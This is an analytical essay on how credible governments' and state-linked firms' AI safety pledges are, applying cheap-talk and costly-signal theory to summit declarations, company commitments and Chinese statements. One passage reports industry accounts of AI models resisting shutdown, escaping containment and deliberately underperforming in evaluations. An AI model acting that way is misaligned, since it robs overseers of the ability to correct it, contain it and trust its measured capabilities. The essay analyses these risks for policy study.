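# How far states' public AI safety statements can be believed: signalling, safety-washing and denial

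## What counts as a state's AI safety statement, and what can lie behind it?

A state's AI safety statement is a public claim or promise by a government, or a firm close to one, about how it keeps artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Such harm can come from misuse (for example, help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), accidents, or systems that their operators can no longer control. Most of these statements concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Companies build most frontier models, so company promises count too, especially those of state-linked firms, which a government owns, funds, directs or relies on so closely that their statements may serve its purposes.

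Scholars of international relations would call all of these signals, meaning statements or actions by which one party tries to change what another believes about its intentions or practice. False promises are signals too, which makes it hard for outsiders to know which signals to believe.

### The kinds of statement

The best-known kind is the summit declaration. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, together with the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. The governments "affirm" that people should develop and use AI safely, and they warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They "resolve" to cooperate, support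 a research network and keep talking. They hold that developers of unusually powerful systems bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and they "encourage" openness about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They do not undertake to test models themselves, open laboratories to inspectors or hold back releases, and in two places they allow for policies that differ with "national circumstances". The UK government's press release (2023) hailed a "world-first agreement" that established "a shared understanding", and the second phrase is fair because the governments agreed on little more than that.

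A smaller group went a little further the next day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on safety testing. China is not listed, and the list doesn't show whether China declined or the UK did not invite it.

Governments also arrange pledges by companies. On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen firms, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (archive copy: AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The firms promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at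 all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. These commitments are far more definite than anything in the Bletchley text, but they are voluntary, and whether the firms kept them is a separate question. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

A national framework sets out a government body's view of the risks and of what developers ought to do about them. TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, quotes the committee's warning that AI might outrun "human anticipation and control". The committee also covered industry reports of models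 that resisted shutdown, broke out of containment or deliberately underperformed in evaluations. The framework is useful evidence of what Chinese officials think worth writing down, but it doesn't show how many laboratories act on it.

Leaders' speeches are even looser. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He gave no date for any of these measures and named no body responsible for them. But in the same speech he made promises to developing countries that anyone can check in 2031: 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes within five years, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

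A bilateral understanding may leave even less of a written record. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, afterwards told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that AI makes. Bessent ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). But the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The Chinese readout, the government's published account of the meeting, differed from Bessent's account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both Bessent and Xinhua, the Chinese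 state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should together "ensure that AI remains under human control". The passage that Rediff quotes does not mention military decisions.

Finally, a government can make a statement by founding an institution. China's AI safety institute, the China AI Safety & Development Association, dates from February 2025, and MIRI notes that three prominent scientists in its leadership have spoken publicly about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union had already affirmed the importance of coordinating such work across borders. Unlike a speech, an institute has staff and publications that outsiders can examine, but they can tell little from its name about whether it is allowed to examine unreleased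 models or block their release.

### One pledge, four explanations

Suppose a government and its leading AI company jointly publish the pledge "We test every frontier model before release." This example is invented, but it resembles many real pledges. It has four possible explanations.

The statement may be sincere and carried out. In that case the company has a testing team, a list of models, and reports dated before the launches. Someone there has the authority to postpone a release, and may have used it.

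The officials may also have meant what they wrote but failed to make it happen. Perhaps the company could not hire enough specialists, the ministry had no legal power to insist, a rival launched early, and the tests slipped to the week after release. The ministry would have records of the attempt, such as a budget request or an irritated letter. An outsider would see only that the tests were missing, and might not notice even that.

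A third possibility is that the sentence was written for an audience, without regard to actual practice. A foreign ministry may have needed something to announce at a summit, or a company may have needed to reassure investors, and nobody checked with the laboratory whether the sentence was true. It might still be true if the engineers test for their own reasons. How well this explanation fits China depends on whom Beijing is addressing, but it isn't specific to China.

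Officials may also make the statement to mislead. They know that the company skips the tests, or runs them only on its weaker models, and they want others to believe otherwise so that rivals slow down, regulators stay away or trading partners relax their controls. Staff have to keep quiet to maintain the deception, and there may be a showpiece report for visitors.

The published sentence is the same in all four cases. The cases can also overlap, because a state is made up of many people and institutions. A ministry can sincerely repeat a company's false claim, and a pledge that its drafters meant can become a formality under their successors.

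The terms in a statement can also be looser than a newcomer might expect, and "frontier" is an example. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts. A new model that only equalled the best on the market was therefore not covered. The White House changed the comparison in September, when eight more companies signed. The drafters at Bletchley and Seoul included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, which closes that gap. But a state whose best laboratory is a few months behind the leaders could still meet the wording of our invented pledge without testing anything.

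"Release" is no clearer. An intelligence service could use a model in-house without ever releasing it. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks across a model's whole life, including, "as appropriate", before and during training, but the pledge here does not. "Test" could mean months of attack by outside experts or an afternoon with a questionnaire, and the pledge does not commit the state to anything if the result is bad. Tighter wording would make a later breach easier to spot, but it would not show whether the state means to keep its promise. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when it is as easy to publish if false as if true and nobody can check it.

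### Safety-washing, denial and deception

Safety-washing means presenting an AI programme as safer, or more concerned with safety, than its practice supports. The word comes from greenwashing, which the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while saving on laundry. Delmas and Burbano (2011), two management scholars, define greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it. Their definition does not depend on motive. Burbano has also told Columbia Business School that greenwashing can happen without a plan to deceive. If a firm rewards managers for the number of their environmental messages, they may send them without checking what the firm is actually doing.

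Ethics-washing came next, a term that Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner complained that technology companies and policymakers were offering ethics as an easy substitute for law. The European Commission planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asked why it did not simply call for the rights to be put into effect. People cannot go to court over a guideline. He wanted serious commitments to meet six conditions, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment and the law conflict. The Bletchley Declaration does badly on those two conditions, though the states that signed it might fairly reply that they were opening a conversation.

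Writers on AI risk then applied the pattern to safety. *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a company that sets up a safety team, features it in the press and gives it little power. A commenter there objected that emissions can be measured, but there is no agreement on the correct approach to AI safety, so people may use the charge of safety-washing against anyone whose approach they dislike. This is a strong objection to sweeping verdicts on a vague claim, such as "our AI is secure and controllable". It is a much weaker objection to comparing a speaker's specific claim with the same speaker's conduct, because if the company in our example runs no tests, its pledge is false on every theory of safety.

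Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, for capability gains that someone presents as safety gains. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen general-ability benchmarks into one capability score per model, then checked how closely the models' rankings on supposed safety benchmarks followed that score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions used to gauge how well a model meets human preferences. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. So a developer could build a bigger model, get a higher "alignment" score and truthfully report the rise as progress on safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns of the same practice. Ren and colleagues found that many benchmarks leave room for it, not that any developer has done it. The finding still matters for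 our pledge, because even a real test, honestly reported, may measure the wrong thing.

Denial and deception are older terms from military intelligence. Denial prevents information from reaching an adversary, and deception deliberately supplies false information (Doyle, 2025). Deception also includes arranging true information so that it misleads. Suppose the invented company's tests show that its new model gives real help with a pathogen. A government that suppresses the report is practising denial. A government that publishes the report with altered results, or publishes only the reassuring chapters as if they were the whole report, is practising deception. A government is safety-washing if it issues an impressive framework and lets readers suppose that a large team is at work when two people do the testing part-time. This starts to become deception once the government knows that readers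 will get the wrong idea and wants them to.

Denial can therefore consist of silence, whereas safety-washing requires a statement. Silence can also be legitimate. Publishing how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Bad actors can use the same exemption, and the two uses look the same from outside.

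An implementation gap is the difference between what someone pledged and what they did, whatever the reason. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024, nearly six months later, that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Bad faith could explain this, but so could a dispute over security terms, a shortage of staff on either side, or legal obstacles. The gap was real and worth reporting, but it is evidence of conduct. Showing intent would require further evidence, such as a document in which the speaker planned the breach beforehand. Similarly, a company that tests its models may be doing so for reasons unrelated to its pledge.

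Dismissing all of these statements is as lazy as believing them all, because it treats a company that tests its systems the same as one that lies. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) calls the corresponding habit in technology ethics "ethics bashing".

### Why outsiders need an answer

Outsiders must often judge whether a closed programme in another country would stop, tell anyone or press on if it found that its newest system could break into power grids or was evading its operators. Other governments cannot go in and inspect the laboratory. Intelligence services may know something, but most analysts, legislators and journalists do not see what they collect. Public statements are free, plentiful and often in English, which makes them the easiest evidence to get and also the easiest to fake.

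People already draw large conclusions from states' AI safety statements. MIRI presents its collection of Chinese statements as "demonstrating their desire to coordinate" on AI. That may well be right, and some of the people it quotes have held their views for years. But a government would make such speeches and declarations under any of the four explanations, so the collection is better evidence of what Chinese officials are willing to say than of what Chinese laboratories do. A memo collecting the best American statements would have the same weakness.

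Reading another state's intentions was hard long before AI. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, the question that mattered most to Kennedy was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, and counting missiles could not answer it. Misjudging an AI safety promise can do harm either way. A government that believes a false promise may leave itself unprepared for an accident or an attack, and it gives the other state credit for safety work that state hasn't done. A government that disbelieves a true promise may rush out its own models to keep pace with a rival that was in fact holding back, which gives the rival a reason to speed up.

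## When does a promise tell an outsider anything?

A pledge is evidence of good faith only if a government acting in bad faith would have been less likely to make it. A hypothetical promise to test every frontier model before release does not meet this condition, because a government can easily make it whether or not the laboratory has run a single test. Outsiders can still learn from a statement when the speaker and the listener want enough of the same things, or when the speaker does something that a liar would be unwilling to do.

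### When cheap talk still informs

Farrell and Rabin complained in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that economists were inconsistent about cheap talk, sometimes assuming that people who can talk to each other will generally reach a good outcome, and sometimes that nobody should believe talk because it is free. Farrell and Rabin thought both views were wrong. Whether talk can be believed depends a lot on how far the two sides' interests coincide, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) set out the extremes. If speaker and listener want the same outcome in every circumstance, the speaker can tell the whole truth and the listener can believe it. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener can learn nothing from what the speaker says.

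Most pairs of governments are somewhere in between, a case that Crawford and Sobel (1982) model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, one party knows something that the other does not and sends a message about it. The other then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only a range within which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

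Suppose a government knows how dangerous its newest model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while a foreign government knows only that every level is equally likely. The foreign government wants its precautions, such as export controls and defence spending, to match the danger. The first government finds those precautions a nuisance and wants them 10 points lower. The foreign government then cannot rely on exact reports. If it believed them, a first government with a model at 60 would report 50. The foreign government would learn to add 10, the first would start reporting 40, and before long the reports would mean nothing.

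A government can still be believed if it uses only two vague messages, "manageable" for anything below 70 and "serious" for anything above. The foreigners answer the first with precautions of 35 and the second with 85, the middle of each range. A government whose model is at 70 wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from both responses, so either message suits it equally. Below 70 it prefers to send "manageable" and above 70 it prefers "serious", so it has no reason to lie. If the gap between the precautions the two sides want grows from 10 points to 25, the dividing line moves up to 100 and every government reports "manageable", however bad its model. If the gap shrinks to 5, three messages can be believed.

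In this example, the reassuring word covers 70 points of the scale and the alarming word only 30. That is a good reason to pay more attention when a government admits a problem than when it says all is well.

A message can inform buyers in a real market even if any seller could send it. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. Any seller can list at a round number, but one who is in no hurry doesn't want the lower offers, so buyers can reasonably take the round number as a sign of willingness to deal.

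Governments have some shared interests in AI and some conflicting ones. Beijing and Washington would both lose if a model escaped its operators' control or helped a terrorist make a pathogen, so either can warn the other about such a danger and expect to be taken seriously. But their interests conflict over who should slow down. A government's claim that it is not racing is nearly worthless as evidence, because a government that was racing would have every reason to say the same.

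Some statements are harder to fake than others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, places cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end, people can withhold information but cannot lie, because listeners can verify whatever they say. A minister's assurance that testing took place is close to cheap talk, while a test report detailed enough for others to rerun the tests is close to the verifiable end. The report's publishers may still have left out the worst results.

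### Signals that a liar would not pay for

The idea of a costly signal comes from the economics of hiring. Michael Spence's 1973 paper considered employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. As Quek (2020) recalls in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Spence assumed that education did not raise productivity. Employers could still learn something from a degree, as long as less able people found it harder to get.

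Suppose a government wants a rival to believe that it tests its AI models. The rival's belief is worth 10 to the government, in whatever units it uses to weigh trade, security and prestige, and the effort of issuing a press release subtracts 0.1. If the rival believed press releases, a sincere government and an insincere one would each gain 9.9 by issuing one. Both would therefore do so, and the rival would have no grounds for believing either. Game theorists call this pooling. Governments still issue the releases because doing so takes little effort and spares them the slight embarrassment of being the only country with nothing to announce.

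Now suppose the government can open its laboratory to foreign inspectors. A sincere government loses 4 by doing so, in staff time, disruption and a few revealed secrets. An insincere one loses 19, because it must either build the testing programme it has been pretending to have or stage one for the visitors and risk exposure. The sincere government still comes out 6 ahead and admits the inspectors, while the insincere one would end up 9 behind and refuses, so the rival can tell them apart.

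Allowing inspection is a credible signal because it costs a sincere government 4 and an insincere one 19. If it cost both 4, both would allow it, and if it cost both 19, neither would. An expensive gesture therefore proves little if it costs both kinds of government about the same, as a lavish summit does.

The example can fail if the sincere government also has a reason for secrecy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, notes that a country may want to hide details of its AI development so that adversaries don't learn how to build more capable systems. Suppose this raises the harm of inspection to the sincere government from 4 to 12. Opening the laboratory would now leave it 2 worse off, so it refuses, as the insincere government does. An outsider can then no longer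 conclude from a refusal that a government is insincere.

The outsider could offer a larger reward, so that the sincere government accepts inspection and the insincere one still refuses. If passing an inspection brought relief from export controls worth 15, the sincere government would gain 3 by accepting and the insincere one would lose 4. The reward has to stay below 19, or the insincere government will also find it worthwhile to accept and fake compliance. The other remedy is to find a technical way for inspectors to check a claim without seeing everything around it. In practice, the outsider doesn't know these figures and has to guess how much secrecy matters to the other government, which has a strong reason to exaggerate if it wants to refuse.

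### Four ways to pay

Political scientists adopted the idea to explain how states convince each other. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between sinking costs, which means bearing a cost up front, for example by mobilising troops, and tying hands, which means arranging to suffer later if you don't follow through. Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, noticed that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on the sender doing as it said. Fearon had covered only two of the four possible combinations.

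Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner matched all four to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their examples of tying hands are policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test and evaluate models. Most of the summit pledges are also of this type. Tying hands brings no penalty at the time, and none later if the government keeps its word.

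A promise tells an outsider something only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. Suppose a government would gain 20 by breaking its promise, perhaps because it could deploy a decisive cyber weapon months before anyone else, and would lose 5 in the resulting scandal. Breaking the promise leaves it 15 ahead. Anyone who knows these figures should ignore the promise from the start, since it restrains only a government that would have behaved well anyway. The government also faces the scandal only if somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected loss falls from 5 to 1, and the penalty would have to exceed 100 to outweigh the gain.

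CSET's examples of sunk costs are licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, and large investments in testing facilities. The money is gone whatever the government does next. But an outsider learns very little from a testing facility if a government that never meant to use it would still build it for prestige alone.

Quek adds installment costs, which the sender will pay later regardless of how it behaves. His example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, which has to be guarded and maintained every year. CSET's examples for AI are sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. A government can stop paying, however. Quek accepts that some installment costs create their own commitment problem, and that a sender may have to tie its hands in another way before anyone believes it will keep paying.

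His other addition is reducible costs. The sender pays these up front and gets some of the money back, or some other benefit, by doing as it said. Bomb shelters for civilians are an example, because the money is wasted unless the government is prepared to fight. CSET suggests investments in more interpretable models (ones whose workings people can follow), a commitment to help develop AI investment standards, and alternative design principles for AI systems. These fit the definition loosely. A company may want interpretable models for commercial reasons, in which case the investment is weak evidence about its promises. Patell and Guest raise this objection about research into getting models to follow their written specifications.

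Patell and Guest describe a purer but much stranger case. The United States could house a large stock of AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It would still use the chips remotely, but would lose them if it attacked a rival it had promised to leave alone. They admit that this is far outside normal policy, that nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and that a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back.

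Quek also tested whether people find such signals believable. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each of them read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory, and what the threat cost X on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. These were the average ratings:

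| Type of signal | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In Quek's experiments, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, except where the side making the threat could recover the cost by carrying it out. The small drops in credibility between cost levels 0 and 2 may be chance, and so may the rise from 0 to 10 for installment costs. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of the participants who read about a free threat found it credible, so a government can reasonably hope to impress the public with a press release. However, Quek tested threats rather than promises, and his participants could read the cost off a scale.

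### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Fearon's troops and Quek's bomb shelters are ways of persuading an opponent that you will fight. A safety pledge is usually meant to reassure the listener. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder to make credible, and his reasons apply to AI with little adjustment.

Peaceful intentions are harder to prove than a willingness to fight. A leader who really will fight for an island sees no risk in staking his reputation on a public threat, because he never expects to back down, whereas a bluffer who does the same takes a serious risk. A state that cuts its army or gives up a weapon becomes easier to attack, whether by the state it is trying to calm or by another, even if it is sincere. So sincere states tend to hold back and send weak signals, which insincere states can easily copy.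 A government that shelved a powerful model to calm one rival would face the same problem, since it would also lose ground to all the others.

Promises are even harder to believe when they come from a rising power. A weak state with hostile aims benefits from cooperating until it is strong, because revealing those aims early would provoke opposition while others can still stop it. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which was cooperating with American-led institutions. Some American observers noted that even a China that wanted to overturn those institutions would have cooperated while its economy was growing. A rising state's threats are more believable, because a state that is willing to fight now will be more willing as it grows stronger.

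It can also be hard to tell why a state is acting. China's push in the South China Sea might be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States minds some of these motives much more than others. A state with hostile aims will claim the most harmless motive. Similarly, a government could turn inspectors away from an AI laboratory to hide a weapons project and say it was protecting trade secrets.

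Joining an institution doesn't settle whether a state's promise is sincere. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that institutions can influence states by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals. Yoder cautions that a state that wants to rewrite the rules may still find it worth joining, so building and paying for an institution is better evidence of support than membership. But a friendly state may also leave others to pay. In the late 19th century, Britain had trouble telling whether the protectionist United States disliked the open trading order or was enjoying it for free. A country that attends every AI safety summit but contributes nothing to the testing work is hard to judge for the same reason.

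Yoder thinks reassurance is possible, and Gorbachev's troop cuts are the well-known example of it working. He suggests that a worried state can help by adopting a limited policy of containment whatever the other side does. A hostile state then has less to gain from pretending to be cooperative, so cooperative gestures become more believable.

### Promises about a more powerful future

Many AI pledges are about what a government will do once it has systems much stronger than today's. Patell and Guest study an extreme case, in which AI might give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every field of power indefinitely. Its rivals might attack first to prevent that, so the leading country would want to promise convincingly that it won't use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest write about the United States, and they say such an advantage may never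 be possible.

They describe two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a signal that is impressive today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The prospect of losing a billion dollars, or the good opinion of allies, might no longer restrain it. The type-shift problem is that the people in charge may change, or change their minds. Voters may elect someone more aggressive, or the same leaders may find dominance more attractive once it is within reach.

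Their appendix models this as a game. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and State B does not. A sends a signal of size *m*. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would lower each state's payoff by *c*. If B holds off, A obtains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth *V_D* to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and it lowers B's payoff by *V_B*, which is more than *c*.

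A promise can tie A's hands, so that A incurs a penalty *m* only if it breaks its word. In the basic game, such a promise produces no separating equilibrium, because an aggressive A can make the same promise as a restrained one, escape the war, and decide later what to do. At worst it keeps its word and gains nothing, which is still better than fighting. But if the gain from breaking the promise, *V_D*, is no larger than *m*, even an aggressive A will keep it, so B can safely leave A alone without knowing which type of state it faces. With the earlier figures, a gain of 20 and a penalty of 5, the promise fails. It would hold if the penalty were at least 20.

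Sunk costs do worse. If both types pay *m* whatever they do later, no amount can separate them, because an aggressive government gains more from avoiding the war and would pay any amount that a restrained one would. Inspection can separate them because an aggressive government has more to lose from letting inspectors see what is going on in its laboratory. But inspectors see only what is going on now, and a clean laboratory this year is limited evidence about a promise that falls due in ten years.

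Tied-hands promises, which carry a penalty if broken, can be an exception. An aggressive government would refuse to make one, and so show that it is aggressive, if the penalty were large enough and it feared leaving its lead unused more than it feared a war. It might have that fear if it expected rivals to catch up and threaten it, but that is a lot to assume.

For the type-shift problem, Patell and Guest let *p* be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before the advantage arrives. B expects to lose *p* times *V_B* by waiting and *c* by fighting, so it waits only if *p* is no more than *c* divided by *V_B*. If B would lose 10 in a war and 100 if destroyed, it will attack when *p* is above one in ten, even if it is certain that A's present leaders are sincere. Patell and Guest offer this as a way their hand-tying result can break down, but that happens only if the new leaders could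 gain at least as much by breaking the promise as they would lose from the penalty *m*.

Real governments are less certain than State B. They may doubt that AI could ever produce such an advantage, or that A will get there first. A government that sees a one-in-five chance of A gaining the advantage first can, on the same figures, tolerate a one-in-two chance of drift. Patell and Guest argue that when a rival has such doubts, several modest measures layered together might be enough to keep it from attacking. They regard private diplomatic assurances as typical cheap talk, but they think steady contact over the years has some value because it gives a rival fresh evidence each time the leaders or their aims change.

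Most safety pledges are much less ambitious than a promise never to misuse superhuman AI. A government or company that skips its tests usually gains a few weeks on a competitor, and a moderate penalty could outweigh that gain if someone was likely to notice. So a narrow promise about testing may deserve more belief than the grander one, even when the same person makes both.

### Who would punish a broken pledge?

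Tying hands depends on an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for publicly breaking a promise. In Fearon's version, the damage comes from domestic audiences. Democratic leaders can clearly be punished through elections and by an open opposition, so many scholars concluded that democracies can send more credible signals than autocracies. If they are right, an American pledge on AI should be more credible than an otherwise identical Chinese one.

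Other research, including Weeks (2008) and Weiss (2013), both cited by Quek, suggests that audience costs matter under authoritarian governments too. An autocrat has no election to lose, but his colleagues may be able to remove him, and he may struggle to calm a public he has stirred up. Some also doubt that audience costs matter under any government. Quek quotes Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

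This dispute may matter less for AI pledges than it seems to, because it is mostly about threats. People who would punish a leader for backing down from a threat won't necessarily punish him for breaking a promise to a rival. Yoder reports experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent, though Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that points the other way. Still, it is hard to picture many American voters turning on a president for releasing a model he had promised Beijing to hold back, especially if the release helped the United States. It is no easier to picture senior figures in the Chinese Communist Party turning on Xi for breaking the same promise to Washington.

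Foreign audiences could help punish a broken promise. Allies might conclude that a government which breaks its word to a rival will break its word to them. Yoder thinks this works only if the allies matter to that government, could turn to another partner, and disapprove of what it did. Many American allies depend on the United States for their security, and they might be pleased to see it pull ahead of China. Patell and Guest add that a country with a decisive advantage might not care what other countries thought.

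The type of government probably does affect whether anyone hears about a broken promise. Journalists, courts and opposition politicians make discovery more likely, and a government that controls the press makes it less likely. But democracies give up much of this advantage when they classify a programme. The US Secretary of Defense can waive the normal reporting rules for the most sensitive military projects, and then only a few people on the congressional defence and intelligence committees learn about them. Patell and Guest propose ending such waivers for weapons that come out of AI, as a signal of restraint. The signal would work because more people could find out and object.

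A government's pledge to its own citizens is more likely to bind it than a pledge to a foreign rival. If officials promise that a medical chatbot is safe and its advice poisons people, citizens have been hurt and have good reason to be angry, in China as much as in the United States. If officials promise a rival that they will not build a certain cyber weapon and then build it, the people best placed to punish them at home may be the ones who wanted the weapon.

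## Whom are China's AI safety statements addressed to?

If a pledge binds a government more tightly when its own people hear it, outsiders need to know whom China's pledges are addressed to. The audience abroad for Chinese officials' statements on AI safety includes the American government, the governments of developing countries and foreign scientists. The audience at home is ministries, provincial officials and companies, who search their leaders' speeches for instructions. Officials warn about dangerous AI in Chinese as well as in English, though the emphasis shifts with the audience. If they warned only in English, there would be good reason to think the warnings were for show.

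### One Chinese word, two English ones

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both safety and security, so anyone translating it into English has to choose. English-speaking AI researchers mostly use "safety" for keeping a system from causing accidents or escaping control, and "security" for protecting it, or a country, against attackers. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in English that China and the United States were starting to agree on the importance of "AI safety and security". The Chinese translation, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), uses the single word 安全 for both.

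A foreign reader who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese pledge may think of models that evade their operators, while a Chinese company thinks of censorship. According to China Media Project, a research group, the AI testing standards that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued in March 2025 list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. When China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two offered none and instead described the government's work to preserve ethnic cultures.

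These findings are a good reason not to read a Chinese promise of 安全 as a promise about runaway AI. But Western developers also test for some of the 31 risks, and a regulator can worry about both dissent and runaway models.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that 可控 ("controllable") can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The word 失控 ("loss of control") is narrower, and she thinks Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 was the first known time he used it specifically about AI. She isn't sure he meant what Western researchers mean by it. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech described human control as including the preservation of human judgement and power in an age of AI, which is much broader than getting a model to obey.

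Both language versions exist for Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), and for the document that launched China's AI safety institute in 2025. Most of the English is faithful, but there are some telling differences:

| Text | Close to the Chinese | Published English |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech | China gives equal weight to development and safety (发展和安全并重) | China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
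| Xi's speech | China keeps contributing "Chinese solutions" (中国方案) | China "has been contributing steadily to the global AI governance" |
| The institute's name | China AI Development and Safety Research Network (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) | China AI Safety and Development Association |
| The institute's launch document | Give early warning (预警) of AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | "Set early warning thresholds" for such systems |
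| The institute's launch document | Combat the making and spreading of false information | "Combat the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" |

In the first row, the Chinese version places safety alongside development, while the English version only gives safety a high priority. In the fourth row, the English version promises more, because a threshold requires someone to set a definite line and an early warning need not. Both versions mention catastrophic and existential risks, so the drafters were not hiding these risks from Chinese readers.

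Chinese officials sometimes tell foreigners openly that they balance AI development with security. In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told the foreign press that Beijing puts equal emphasis on the two, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The wording of the English version of Xi's speech looks more like a translator's tact than deception, since a provincial government website publishes it paragraph by paragraph beside the Chinese.

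### Speaking abroad and speaking at home

Chinese officials' international statements are aimed largely at developing countries. Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a gathering for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. MIRI quotes the initiative as supporting discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

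The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 proposals include shared safety-testing platforms whose results other countries would recognise, and a worldwide system for sharing information about threats. They also include clean power, data centres and help for the Global South to build its own AI, according to the translation in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, welcomed the safety measures but pointed out that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for any of them. The plan also came out in the conference's name, not directly from the central government.

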